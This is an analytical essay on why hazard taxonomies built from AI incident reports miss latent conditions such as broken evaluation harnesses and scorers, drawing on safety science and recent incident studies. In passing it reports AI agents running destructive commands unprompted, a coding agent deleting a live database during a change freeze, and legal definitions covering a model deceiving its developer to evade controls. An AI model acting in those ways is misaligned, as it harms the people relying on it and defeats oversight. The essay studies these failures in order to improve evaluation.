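# Hazard taxonomies built from incident reports, and the conditions they miss

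## Hazards, incidents and latent conditions

A hazard taxonomy is a set of categories for the ways a system can cause harm. Safety engineers, regulators and, more recently, AI researchers often build one by collecting and sorting reports of things that went wrong. This method can miss faults that have not yet led to an incident. For example, a smoke alarm with a dead battery looks like any other, and if no fire breaks out, nobody files a report. Someone who compiles a list of household hazards from fire reports may never come across the dead battery.

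Alarms that don't work are common. CPSC, the US regulator of household goods, commissioned the *Survey on Use and Functionality of Smoke and Carbon Monoxide Alarms* (2024), for which interviewers went door to door and tested 1,314 alarms in 985 homes. The survey estimated that 15% of US households have alarms but none that work, compared with 1% that have no alarm. Of the households that believed all their alarms worked, 16% had at least one with a fault.

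Real fire statistics do include dead batteries. Ahrens (2019), in *Smoke Alarms in U.S. Home Fires*, estimated that in 2012–2016 US fire departments attended about 25,700 home fires a year in which an alarm should have sounded and did not. A dead battery explained 25% of those failures and a missing or disconnected one 43%. The category exists only because a fire tested the alarm and a firefighter inspected it afterwards. Few cases meet both conditions. Ahrens also cites an older survey in which households dealt with 97% of home fires without the fire department. And the 15% of US households with a dead battery amount to something like twenty million homes, nearly all of which will get through the year without a serious fire.

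### The basic terms

A hazard is a state of a system that can lead to a loss when other conditions are unfavourable. This definition is close to the one in Leveson and Thomas's *STPA Handbook* (2018), the manual for System-Theoretic Process Analysis, a method for finding hazards in the control and feedback between a system's parts. The handbook defines a loss as the loss of anything stakeholders value, such as a life, an aircraft, a mission or a reputation. In one of its examples, a chemical plant releases toxic material, but the wind keeps it away from people and nobody is harmed. The release is still a hazard because engineers cannot control the weather, and in different weather the release would lead to a loss.

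An incident is an event that causes harm or crosses an approved limit. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. Both happen on a particular date, whereas a hazard may have been present since the system was built.

A latent condition is a standing weakness that has no visible effect until something else combines with it. In the house with the dead alarm, the battery is the latent condition, and the hazard is that the family could sleep through a fire. Leveson and Thomas strictly separate hazards from their causes. They warn that an analyst who begins with failed components easily overlooks less obvious routes to the same hazard. Here, for example, a closed bedroom door could muffle a working alarm. Working lists often mix hazards with causes, which does little harm as long as each entry describes something already true of the system before any event.

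### Reason's distinction

The idea of a latent condition comes from James Reason, a psychologist at the University of Manchester who studied disasters in complex technologies. Reason (1990), in *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems*, distinguishes two ways people contribute to accidents. Active failures are errors and violations that have an immediate bad effect, and are usually committed by people at the controls, such as pilots, train drivers and control-room staff. Latent failures are decisions or actions whose damage can lie dormant for a long time, until they combine with a local trigger to breach the system's defences. Designers, managers, regulators and maintenance staff are most likely to make them.

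One of Reason's cases is the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which left Zeebrugge in 1987 with its bow doors open. Leaving the doors open was the active failure. Reason found that the contributing conditions included an overworked, understaffed crew, pressure from management to keep to a tight docking schedule, and unsuitable docking facilities that left the ship nose-down at an unusually high tide. All of these except the tide existed before the voyage.

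In *Human error*, Reason (2000) writes of latent "conditions" where he had earlier written of "failures". The newer word fits better because, as he says there, a decision that introduces a weakness into a system may be a mistake but need not be. An investigator who looks only for somebody's error can therefore miss it. The same paper presents his Swiss cheese model, in which each layer of defence is a slice with holes and an accident needs the holes in many slices to line up. His examples of lasting holes include "untrustworthy alarms and indicators". *Good and bad reasons* (Larouzee, 2020) describes the model as one of the most popular among practitioners and safety scientists, and as widely criticised. This section relies only on the model's simpler underlying claim that a defence can have a hole in it for years without anyone getting hurt.

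Reason argued in 1990 that nobody can foresee all the local triggers of an accident, but that people with enough access to a system and enough knowledge of it can assess its latent failures beforehand. He thought most organisations lacked the means to do this, and he sketched four channels through which they could learn about their own safety. Accident reporting already exists nearly everywhere, but he judged that it mostly supplies "too little and too late", since the events managers want to prevent have already occurred. Audits of unsafe acts could supply more, though the results seldom reach anyone above supervisors. The other two channels would carry information about latent failures themselves, but Reason rarely saw them in place.

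His own figures count only causes found by working backwards from events, a weakness that bears directly on taxonomies. They come from an analysis by the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body, of 180 reports of significant events at nuclear plants. The analysts identified 387 root causes. Operators had initiated only about 8% of these, and most of the rest came from maintenance or from decisions higher up. The figures are good evidence that latent failures are common among the causes of reported events, but they don't show how many other latent failures existed in the same plants without contributing to an event.

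Reason compared latent failures to pathogens living in a body. He called the terms of the comparison "unacceptably vague" and conceded that it would be worthless if investigators could identify such failures only by looking back at a particular accident.

### AI incidents and AI hazards

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has tried to fix the vocabulary for AI. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI incidents and related terms*, define an AI incident as an event, a circumstance or a series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to harm. Four sorts of harm count:

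- injury or damage to people's health
- disruption of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment

The definition of an AI hazard is the same except at one point: the event or circumstance "could plausibly lead to an AI incident".

In principle, the OECD's definition of an "AI hazard" can include silent conditions, because a "circumstance" need not be an event. Perset and Aranda add that hazards include elements of a system's design, training and operating context, but they also count near misses as hazards. The term therefore covers both a near miss that a dozen people saw and a flaw that nobody has noticed, and the near miss is much more likely to reach a database.

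Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, instead distinguish "issues", which are conditions of a system, from "incidents", which are events that did harm or could have. This distinction is more useful for understanding what reports can reveal, because people mostly report events.

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the main definitions of an incident. The AI Incident Database, a public collection, accepts alleged harm and near harm, while the EU AI Act's "serious incident" requires harm that has happened. California's SB 53 goes further in one respect. Its "critical safety incident" includes a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls, if this materially raises catastrophic risk, but excludes the same behaviour inside an evaluation designed to elicit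 it. The paper also notes that mature high-risk industries track near misses systematically, while AI has no widely adopted system for doing so. Such a system would still record only events, so under any of these definitions it would miss a condition that has not yet produced even a near miss.

### What people use a hazard taxonomy for

Existing AI taxonomies use different criteria. Among those that Sidhu and colleagues review, the MIT AI Risk Repository has one scheme for causes (which entity acted, whether intentionally, and when) and another for harms, with seven domains and 24 subdomains. The Goals, Methods, and Failures taxonomy labels each incident with the AI system's purpose, the technology it uses and the technical cause of the failure. The MIT schemes began as classifications of risks, and an incident tracker later adopted them. An incident-derived taxonomy instead gets its categories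 from sorting reported incidents.

Such lists serve three purposes, and they differ in how much a missing category matters.

A taxonomy's everyday purpose is to classify reports. Whoever files a report needs a category that colleagues would also have chosen. Filing reveals missing categories, because a report that fits nowhere goes under "other", and when "other" grows, somebody adds a category. Sidhu and colleagues give the example of a technology-based taxonomy designed before the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models. It would now put most incidents under "other". A hazard that never produces a report poses no problem for classification, because there is nothing to file.

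A taxonomy also helps a team choose what to test. A team with money for six tests can pick six from the list. A fuller list would give it a better choice, and it may well regret what it never thought of, but each test it runs is as useful as it would have been with a longer list.

A developer may also use a taxonomy to argue that nothing important was missed. They go through every category, find each hazard absent or under control, and conclude that the system is safe enough to release. This conclusion is justified only if the list contains every hazard that matters. If a category is missing, the conclusion can be wrong, however carefully the developer checked the others.

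Coverage is the name for what that argument needs:

coverage = hazards present in the system for which the taxonomy has a category ÷ all hazards present in the system

A taxonomy's coverage is the share of the system's hazards that it includes, counting hazards nobody knows about. Suppose a system has 20 hazards and 12 of them have led to reports. A taxonomy built from those reports has a place for every report, but its coverage is only 60%. A thousand more reports about the same 12 hazards would not change that. The taxonomy would still look complete to the people who maintain it, and more so with each report that fits. The percentage is also a crude measure because it counts trivial and grave hazards equally, while the argument for release depends on which eight are missing.

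A broad enough category doesn't solve the problem either. An entry called "other" or "testing failure" nominally covers a great deal, but it gives an engineer nothing to look for. Sidhu and colleagues list among their open problems whether incident categories can be exhaustive without becoming too coarse to be informative.

### The parts of an AI evaluation

An evaluation is a test of what an AI model can do or tends to do. Developers use evaluations to detect dangers in time to act on them.

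Suppose a developer wants to know, before releasing a model, whether it can break into a computer network without human help. Testers build ten practice networks, each with a real software flaw and a hidden file, and let the model try each one ten times, for 100 runs in total. Before testing starts, the developer decides that if 20 or more runs succeed, it will release the model with strict safeguards, limiting access to vetted customers and closely monitoring use. Otherwise, it will apply the ordinary safeguards.

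| Part | What it is | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Task | The problem for the model to solve, in a given environment | Get into a practice network and copy the hidden file |
| Harness | The software that gives the model its tasks and tools, runs it and records the result | A program that passes the model's commands to the network and returns the replies |
| Model | The AI system under test | The model awaiting release |
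| Transcript | The stored record of what the model received, wrote and did in one run | All commands and replies from one attempt |
| Scorer | The program, model or person that turns a run into a score | A script that checks whether the model submitted the file's contents |
| Decision | What people do on the strength of the score | Strict safeguards at 20 successes or more, ordinary ones below |

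The model succeeds in 4 runs out of 100. It may be poor at breaking into networks, or the harness may be cutting off every reply from the network after a few lines, so the model rarely sees the information it needs. In the second case, a skilled model and an unskilled one might both succeed about 4 times, on the few networks where the first lines are enough. The test is then an uninformative measurement, meaning that its result would be equally likely whether or not the thing tested for is present. Truncated replies are only one possible cause. All 100 runs finish without an error message, and 4% is a typical score for a weak model, so the developer applies the ordinary safeguards.

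The fault in the harness is a latent condition in Reason's sense, an untrustworthy indicator. The hazard is that the developer's choice of safeguards no longer depends on what the model can do. This could also count as an AI hazard under the OECD's definition, since it is a circumstance in the development of an AI system that could plausibly lead to harm. Yet on the day of the release, nothing has happened that anyone would report. Harm follows only if the model has the skill, somebody tries to misuse it, and the remaining defences fail. If the model is as weak as its score indicates, the fault may stay in the harness for years and spoil the test of a stronger successor. If an attack does happen, investigators will have to trace back through many months and several decisions to reach the truncated replies, unlike a dead smoke alarm, which is still in the house that burned.

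Testing can reveal a condition that has not caused an incident. For smoke alarms, a simple test has long existed. The survey's interviewers tested alarms in homes where there had been no fire, and any household can test its own by pressing a button. According to Firehouse's *Latest U.S. Smoke Alarm Data Reinforces Critical Importance of Fire Prevention Week*, a third of US households never do. AI evaluations have no equivalent built-in test, so their developers have to work out what one would involve.

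## How incident reports become categories, and which conditions drop out

Researchers who build a taxonomy from AI incidents usually start from two public collections, the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC repository (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies), where people submit and review cases by hand. Some also use the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which gathers cases from the news automatically. A condition can therefore drop out either before a report reaches a collection or while researchers turn the reports into categories.

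Four recent projects illustrate the second stage. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, sorted 499 incidents by the harm done and the failure behind it. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, studied 695 incidents involving AI agents (systems that carry out tasks for a user) and identified 12 ways that interactions between people and agents fail. Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Incident Registry*, catalogued 487 records about agents. They disclose that their employer sells agent-security products. Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Fails, What Works?*, followed much the same steps, starting from 9,705 media articles, but sorted people's responses to incidents, so they produced a list of remedies rather than hazards.

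### From reports to categories

The first step is to choose sources. Li and colleagues left out the OECD's monitor because software curates it and its definition of an incident is broader than the other two collections' definitions. Kumar and colleagues searched 17 kinds of source, including security advisories, court records and researchers' own disclosures, and found 602 candidates.

Researchers then apply rules for which reports to include. Wang and colleagues began with 3,754 records, narrowed them to 950 candidates and checked each against its news sources. They rejected 255, of which 135 involved a system that was not an agent by their definition, 68 involved a failure outside the interaction between agent and people, and 52 involved no actual failure or harm caused by the agent. The last rule makes sense in a study of failures, but it also excludes latent conditions that have already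 been reported and accepted into a database.

The Agent Incident Registry has a looser rule. It admits flaws that a researcher has only demonstrated, if the record has a working source and a quotation that establishes the event or flaw. At the cut-off date, Kumar and colleagues were holding back another 52 leads that lacked such support.

Coding means attaching labels to each report. Li and colleagues began with harms and failures named in earlier literature, then revised the lists as they read. Two of them labelled each incident with up to two harms and every contributing failure, and settled disagreements by discussion. If a report left it unclear whether harm had occurred, they assumed it had. In one incident, a chatbot persuaded its user to have a dog put down, and they coded it as if the decision had been wrong.

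Wang and colleagues derived most of their categories from the reports. They randomly sampled 200 incidents, briefly described what had broken down in each, and grouped similar descriptions. Popchanovska and colleagues used GPT-5-mini, an OpenAI language model, to extract the measures that each article mentioned. It found measures in about 6,900 articles, and the other 2,800 or so contributed nothing to the taxonomy.

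Draft categories then need merging and splitting. Wang and colleagues separated cases in which users saw a failure too late to stop it from cases in which they tried to stop it and couldn't. They did more than sixteen rounds of such revisions. Popchanovska and colleagues had the model draft a separate taxonomy for each batch of 2,000 incidents, and compared the drafts by hand with an existing MIT list of safety measures. They sorted whatever didn't fit into four new categories, including legal action and plain denial.

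Categories that match no incidents can drop out of a taxonomy. Li and colleagues started their codebook from the literature, so it could include harms that no incident illustrated. They kept these entries in an appendix but left them out of the taxonomy in their findings.

Researchers stop developing the taxonomy when new reports no longer require new categories, a point that qualitative researchers call saturation. Wang and colleagues tested for saturation by checking a random sample of 280 of the 2,775 records their search had left out. They found 23 incidents that they should have included, all of which fitted the existing 12 categories. They concluded that the taxonomy was saturated even though the search had missed incidents.

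### What the builders say about coverage

None of the four groups claims to have captured every hazard. Li and colleagues warn that their data probably don't represent real-world harms in scope or frequency. Both of their sources define an incident as a single event, so harms that build up over months or years, such as a loss of critical thinking, are unlikely to appear. They also suspect that problems in design and development are underreported, partly because companies have no incentive or duty to publish what they find in their own testing.

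Their list of failures fits that suspicion. One of its four groups covers "development and evaluation" and has five entries: hallucination, failures of common sense, failures of safety guardrails, breaches of contextual norms, and weakness against adversarial prompts. All five are ways for the AI system itself to misbehave. The group has no entry for a fault in the evaluation that should have caught the misbehaviour, such as a test that measures nothing, though its name suggests that it would.

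Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the public record seldom includes failures that nobody noticed or that an organisation caught internally. One of their 12 categories is "failure goes undetected", but somebody eventually detected all 152 incidents in it, so the category actually covers failures discovered late. The consultancy Deloitte, for example, gave an Australian government department a A$440,000 report containing invented references, which an outside academic spotted after publication. In another case, a coding agent from the company Lovable wrote a login check with reversed logic, and more than 170 applications shipped with the flaw.

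The same authors also note that none of their 695 incidents involves agents acting for parties whose interests conflict. They think this situation is the most likely to need a new category. They found the gap by thinking about how people might use agents, since no report could have revealed it.

Kumar and colleagues merged 115 duplicate candidates in their registry, but point out that no one can tell from duplicates how many events went undisclosed or undetected. They also matched their records to the ten mechanisms on a list by OWASP, a software security organisation. All 451 records within the list's scope received at least one label. They caution against treating this as validation, because for 175 records the labels came only from matching rules they wrote themselves.

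Popchanovska and colleagues claim a 67% increase in coverage. They attached 23,994 labels to the responses in their set of articles, of which 14,365 belonged to subcategories on the MIT list and 9,629 to new ones. Dividing 9,629 by 14,365 gives 67%. This figure compares label counts within one set of articles, so it doesn't measure the share of hazards that have a category, and it would be different if journalists wrote more about lawsuits.

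### Six filters and an earlier step

Much has already dropped out before any of this sorting begins. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, describe the path into a public incident database as a funnel with six filters:

1. Detection: harm occurs and is detectable.
2. Attribution: somebody recognises the harm as an AI failure.
3. Recording: somebody makes a record of it, and the record survives.
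4. Disclosure: the record reaches a person who reports it.
5. Capture: the database picks up the report.
6. Scope: the report fits the database's definition of an incident.

A case must pass all six filters to reach the database, so if half of all cases passed each one, only one in 64 would get there. The fifth filter can depend on a small group of people. Of the 5,866 submissions to the AI Incident Database that Mengesha and colleagues counted, 123 named contributors made 4,932, mostly by sending in articles they happened to read.

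The harms most likely to be reported as incidents are sudden and dramatic, affect English-speaking people with the means to complain, and come from products that obviously use AI. Slow, diffuse harms are the least likely to be reported. Mengesha and colleagues imagine a credit-scoring model that penalises residents of certain postcodes in a country where English isn't the main language. No resident can afford to pursue the matter, and no journalist covers it. The lender eventually replaces the model without anyone having identified the pattern.

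All six filters apply to harm that has already happened, so a latent condition must lead to a harmful event before it reaches the first one. On the day of release, the harness that cuts off replies in the network break-in test has harmed nobody, so the first filter does not yet apply to it.

Suppose the fault in the harness does contribute to harm a year later, when a criminal uses the released model to break into a hospital's network. The hospital detects the attack, and investigators may establish that an AI model helped. The report then goes under "malicious use", and the fault may never get a category, because the report describes the attack and not the test that should have warned of it. To trace the harm to the harness, somebody would have to ask why the developer had thought the model was weak, and would need the transcripts from the original test. Probably only the developer has these,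 and it has little reason to publish their contents. Even if it did, the account might fall outside a taxonomy's scope. Wang and colleagues, for example, exclude research findings that involve no deployed system.

### Three reasons for a missing category

The number of reports that a condition produces depends on three factors:

expected reports = cases of the condition × chance that a case causes an event × chance that an event becomes a report

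A small value for any of them can keep a category off the list, but the remedies differ.

A condition may exist in only a few systems, or cause harm only once in many thousands of uses. Collecting reports for longer or pooling several databases helps to catch these rare events, because each additional report is another chance to see one.

Other events are common but go unreported. Mengesha and colleagues studied how often chatbots encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them, when US users turned to them for support. The AI Incident Database held two matching incidents for 2024. The researchers estimated that there were 2.4 million such conversations that year, based on usage figures and OpenAI's data on its models' responses. The estimate rests on bold assumptions, including that other companies' chatbots respond as ChatGPT does, but it would have to be about a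 million times too high to match the database. Two reports were enough to give this harm a category, but a less shocking harm with the same gap between events and reports might not have one. Better reporting, surveys or data from the companies would help.

The third possibility is a condition that causes no events. Its second factor is zero, so the product is zero no matter how widespread the condition is or how diligently people report.

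In an invented example, a developer carries out 100,000 evaluation runs in a year. In 1,000 of them, a configuration error leaves the test environment open to the internet, and in 10 of those the model does something visible outside the test, such as probing a stranger's website. People report five of these events. In 30,000 runs, the scorer is broken and returns a normal-looking score whatever the model does.

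| | Open internet access | Broken scorer |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with the condition | 1,000 | 30,000 |
| Events | 10 | 0 |
| Reports | 5 | 0 |

A taxonomy built from these reports has a category for open internet access but none for broken scorers, although broken scorers affect thirty times as many runs. Perfect reporting would raise the number of open-access reports from 5 to 10, and ten times as much testing would raise it to 50, but the number of broken-scorer reports would stay at zero in both cases. Open access may still be the worse hazard, because it may be far more dangerous per run, but a team that works from this taxonomy won't compare the two because broken scorers aren't on its list.

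### Why saturation does not show coverage

Suppose that a category accounts for a share p of all reports, and that a researcher draws n reports independently of one another. Each report has a probability of 1 − p of belonging to some other category. The probability that the category is absent from the whole sample is therefore:

(1 − p)^n

A category that makes up 0.2% of reports, or one in 500, has about a 37% chance of being absent from a sample of 499, the size of Li and colleagues' dataset. The chance is 25% with Wang and colleagues' 695 incidents and falls to 5% at roughly 1,500. These figures assume that reports are independent, but real reports are not, because a striking story prompts journalists to look for more of the same. The true risk of missing a small category is therefore probably higher.

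Wang and colleagues' check found 23 incidents that their search had missed, and none needed a new category. By the same formula, if a category had made up a fifth of the missed incidents, the check would have found no example of it less than 1% of the time, so they can be fairly confident that their search didn't overlook a category that large. For a category with a 5% share, the check would have found no example about 31% of the time.

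For a condition that produces no reports, p is zero and the formula gives 1 for every n, so the broken scorer is certain to be absent from 499 reports, 9,705 or a million. The builders still reach saturation, when each new report fits an existing category, and they reasonably stop. Saturation shows that their categories suit the kind of report their sources supply, but it is no evidence of coverage because it reveals nothing about hazards that generate no reports. Statistical estimates of missing categories have the same problem if they use the same reports.

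p is never exactly zero, since any fault could come to light some day, but a very small p has almost the same effect as zero. If one report in a million concerned a broken scorer, a collection of 10,000 reports would still have a 99% chance of lacking the category.

### Collecting near misses and hazards

One remedy is to collect reports of more than accidents. Aviation has long done this through the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), a voluntary scheme run by NASA, which Kumar and colleagues cite as a model of careful method. ASRS staff merge multiple reports of the same event into one incident, and NASA states that the reports can't be used to estimate how often events happen overall or to establish a stable trend.

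A voluntary scheme records a wider range of events and can also include standing defects, but somebody has to notice the problem and think it worth reporting. Pilots know that something went wrong when two aircraft pass too close to each other. An instrument that gives a wrong but believable reading may go unreported until somebody checks it against another, and so may a broken scorer.

The OECD's monitor records hazards separately from incidents. When Mengesha and colleagues wrote, it held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards. A latent condition could in principle count as a hazard, but the monitor takes its material from a news service. The service groups articles about the same AI-related event, and language models then sort the groups into incidents, hazards and unrelated content. Some entries describe potential vulnerabilities, so the monitor can include a condition that hasn't caused harm,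 but only after somebody has found it and a journalist has written about it.

More than half of the records in the Agent Incident Registry describe weaknesses that people went looking for and documented without any known victim, an exception to the rule that reports follow accidents. Of its 487 records, 199 are flaws reported through responsible disclosure, the practice of telling a vendor about a weakness so that it can be repaired. Another 86 are research demonstrations. Only 5 of these 285 records involve harm to anyone.

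The exception depends on who is looking and what they are looking for. Security researchers mainly look for ways an attacker could exploit a product. One independent research site supplied 75 of the 336 records in the registry's main analysis, so a few people's interests visibly affect what the registry contains. The registry's named attack surfaces include coding agents, browser agents and consumer chatbots, but not evaluations. A scorer that always returns a plausible number doesn't give an attacker access to a system, so security researchers have little reason to look for one.

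### Rules for events and standing conditions

Official rules also determine which reported incidents deserve attention. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, examined whether such rules identify the incidents they should. They drew on AI regulation and on practice in fields such as public health and finance to write a procedure with eight criteria for deciding when an incident needs an international response. They then applied it to ten cases, changing details to see when the outcome would change. The procedure escalated five cases, produced a lower-level alert for two and discarded three.

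The test procedure worked reliably for sudden, severe incidents in which AI's role was clear, such as a state-sponsored espionage campaign. It was less reliable for what Gomez and colleagues call standing conditions, which are continuing, low-level harms across a large population, with no clear beginning or end. Their main example uses OpenAI's estimate that about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users, or some 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. The procedure was designed for discrete events, as are the EU AI Act and California's SB 53.

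The procedure escalated this case only because one of its criteria allows assessors to group many minor cases with a common cause and judge them together. It also has difficulty with continuous, worldwide harms, which always meet the criteria for spreading across borders. If the rules treat that as a trigger, the alert is constant and soon becomes meaningless, and if they don't, the harm goes unnoticed. Gomez and colleagues suggest borrowing a practice from finance, where firms track fraud losses against a baseline and escalate when the losses exceed a set tolerance.

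Standing conditions in this sense already hurt people but produce no single event to report. They differ from latent conditions, which are even harder to detect because there is no harm to measure. Monitoring against a baseline might reveal a scorer that breaks halfway through the year, if the scores shift, but not one that has been broken since the first run, because its scores would have set the baseline.

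One of the discarded cases comes closer to a failed evaluation. OpenAI's internal systems had flagged violent conversations with a user who later carried out a school shooting, and the company allegedly did not alert the authorities. The stress test excluded this case because AI had been a possible means of detecting the danger and had no part in causing it. Safety evaluations are also a means of detecting danger, so a procedure that first screens for harm caused by AI could exclude a report about a broken evaluation for the same reason, even after an accident.

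Gomez and colleagues found no binding AI framework that requires near-miss reports. They argue for mandatory reporting because developers are usually the only ones who can see a hazard before it does harm, and have the least incentive to report it. Mandatory reporting would reveal hazards that developers know about but don't disclose. It would still miss hazards that developers don't notice because they trust a faulty score.

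### What incident-derived lists do well

Lists drawn from theory also have gaps. *Child Safety in Generative AI* (Kong, 2026) relays a concern from earlier research that categories derived from regulation or theory may miss how deployed systems actually fail. The projects above offer some support for this concern. Li and colleagues found one harm that their literature review had missed, which they named "overburdening ecosystems". Several magazines had received so many poor AI-generated submissions that their editors couldn't cope and closed their online submission portals. The MIT list of safety measures, compiled from 13 existing frameworks, had similar gaps. When Popchanovska and colleagues applied it to real responses, 40% of their labels fell into subcategories it lacked.

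Kumar and colleagues used their registry to look for gaps in an existing test. InjecAgent is a set of 1,054 test cases in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. The registry contains 92 failures that involved no attacker, including agents that ran destructive commands unprompted, and 87 of the 92 did real harm. A team that relied on InjecAgent alone would not have tested for any of these failures.

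Incidents can also persuade colleagues who might dismiss an analyst's scenario as far-fetched. In July 2025, for example, a Replit coding agent deleted a company's live database during a freeze on changes. An incident like this proves that a chain of causes can lead to harm, whereas a list of theoretical hazards may include some that never matter.

Kong's own results are less favourable to incident reports. Kong drew up categories from five guidelines by three expert organisations, then searched two incident databases for anything the experts had missed. About 250 incidents matched the search terms and 90 were relevant, but most of these fell into categories the guidelines already covered. Kong's explanation is that reported incidents tend to be extreme cases. However, the finished taxonomy has only six categories, as broad as "education" and "mental health", so most incidents were likely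 to fit one of them. Kong also checked the experts' list only against reported incidents, and that comparison cannot reveal a hazard missing from both.

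## Conditions that make an evaluation uninformative

Auditors who examine evaluations directly have found faults that incident reports don't reveal, such as broken scorers, in some of the best-known tests of AI models. The more a fault weakens the link between a model's ability and its score, the more it matters, and this weakening can be measured exactly using probability theory.

### What a result is worth

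A test result is evidence about a capability only if the capability makes that result more likely or less likely. The likelihood ratio expresses this:

likelihood ratio = probability of the result if the model has the capability ÷ probability of the result if it does not

The updated odds that the model has the capability are the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio. A ratio above 1 raises the odds, and a ratio below 1 lowers them. A ratio of exactly 1 leaves them unchanged, so the measurement is uninformative.

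Suppose that before running the network break-in test, the developer thinks there is a 20% chance that the model has a dangerous level of skill. When the test works, it flags 80% of models with the skill (its sensitivity) and 5% of models without it (its false positive rate). The test doesn't flag this model, so the result is negative.

Suppose 200 of 1,000 models in the same position have the skill. A working test misses 40 of them and correctly clears 760 of the 800 that lack it. Together these make 800 negative results, 40 of them from models with the skill, so a negative result lowers the probability that a model has the skill from 20% to 5%.

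Suppose there is an even chance that the test is broken and always returns a negative. Half of the 1,000 models get the working test and half get the broken one. Among the 200 skilled models, 20 get a negative from the working test and 100 from the broken one. Among the 800 unskilled models, 380 get a negative from the working test and 400 from the broken one. That makes 900 negatives, of which 120, or about 13%, belong to skilled models. If the test is certainly broken, all 1,000 models get a negative, and the probability that a model with a negative is skilled stays at 20%.

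| Chance that the test is broken | Likelihood ratio of a negative | Probability of the skill after a negative |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.21 | 5% |
| 10% | 0.29 | 7% |
| 50% | 0.62 | 13% |
| 100% | 1 | 20% |

The negative result, which is the one the developer welcomes, gives little warning of the fault. A working test would have returned a negative 80% of the time, so a developer who thought the test had a 50% chance of being broken should now put the chance at 56%. A positive result would rule out this fault, because a test with the fault can't produce one.

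### Faults in the scorer

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from real software projects. The model writes a fix, and the scorer runs tests that the model never sees. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a problem whose tests import a function called "get_annotation". The problem description never mentions that name, so a working fix that uses a different name fails as soon as the tests start. This counts as one more failure on a problem that models often fail, and few people would investigate it.

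A scorer can also get the subject matter wrong. *Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (Trashchenkov, 2026) tested three AI agents on electrical engineering, including a task to find the faulty section of a power network. All three named the same section, which fitted both the fault indicators' readings and the pattern of customer complaints. The scorer rejected this answer and accepted only a section that contradicted the readings, because of an off-by-one error in the code that modelled the indicators.

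The benchmark had a self-check, but it couldn't have found this error. The reference solver, which supplies the right answers, used the same function as the scorer, so their answers matched. Trashchenkov noticed the problem only because three different agents had failed in the same way, and now recommends treating any unanimous failure as a possible defect until somebody has inspected it. Trashchenkov concedes that this works only while genuine failures are rare. On a test for a dangerous skill that no model yet has, every model would fail every task.

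An evaluation can also make the opposite error and give credit to an agent that produced nothing. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) audited 2,385 stored runs from a range of agent benchmarks. In one run from WildClawBench, an agent that had to summarise a book chapter opened the file and then stopped without writing anything. The harness's own validity check marked the empty submission as invalid, but the harness still gave it a perfect score. With the check enforced, the score was zero.

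The agent in this case hadn't tried to cheat, so a search for suspicious behaviour would have found nothing. A perfect score also gives people little reason to look for an error. In a test of dangerous skills, unearned credit makes a weak model look strong, and the developer may pay for safeguards it doesn't need. The same fault is worse in a test of good conduct, where a model that crashes on startup will pass if the test counts every run without harmful behaviour as a pass.

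### Faults between the model and the task

Before a model can answer, the harness converts the instructions, history and tool results into tokens, the small pieces of text that a model processes. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (Nguyen, 2026) uses the term "rendering trap" for a configuration detail that silently changes the token sequence while runs still finish and receive scores. The truncated replies in the break-in test have the same effect.

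While preparing a small coding agent for a competition, Nguyen tested it on a local server where the model's name contained "gemma4". Because of that name, the agent software labelled the results of the model's tool calls differently from the competition's configuration. In two comparisons, the local setup solved 3 and 5 of 24 tasks, while the competition's platform solved 4 both times. Nobody could have detected the fault from those scores. Nguyen found it by rebuilding the prompts and comparing their token counts with the server's.

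A harness can also lose the model's earlier reasoning without an error message. The server software reads that reasoning from one data field, but the agent software writes it to another, so the harness has to fill both.

Such traps don't necessarily ruin a score. Nguyen measured the effect of four differences from the competition's configuration in 4,620 runs on 231 tasks, with the analysis fixed in advance, and detected no change in the share of tasks solved. The largest estimated effect was a drop of 2.1 percentage points, though the data are consistent with a drop of up to 5.1. The experiment used a single small model that solves about one task in five, and AI agents did most of the programming, analysis and checking. The experiment is stronger evidence that a rendering trap can go unnoticed than that it does much harm.

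The computers that run a test can fail too. A run may use up its memory or time, or lose its connection to the model. It then ends without an answer, and a simple scorer records a failure, as it would if the model couldn't do the task. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports that infrastructure settings alone can move coding scores by several percentage points, sometimes more than the gap between the leading models. On the benchmark Terminal-Bench 2.0, the largest difference was 6 points, between the most and least generous setups, according to learn-anthropic.pages.dev's *Quantifying Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evals*, an unofficial copy of the post.

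The problem can be worse for individual tasks than the 6-point average suggests. If a task needs more memory than the test computer has, every model will fail it, so the result gives no information about them.

Trashchenkov's benchmark deals with this by classifying each failure. Its software repeats a run only when the infrastructure was at fault, because repeating the agent's own failures would give it extra attempts and inflate its score. It reports results with and without the repeats. Terminal-Bench 4.0 instead recalibrated the time, processing power and memory for its tasks. Most of the remaining errors are refusals and answers that exceed the length limit. Refusals deserve as much care as crashes, since a model that declines to attack a practice network may still be able to.

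### Tasks that every model fails or passes

Some tests work as designed but are still uninformative. If the tasks are too hard, every model scores near zero (a floor effect), and if they are too easy, every model scores near the maximum (a ceiling effect).

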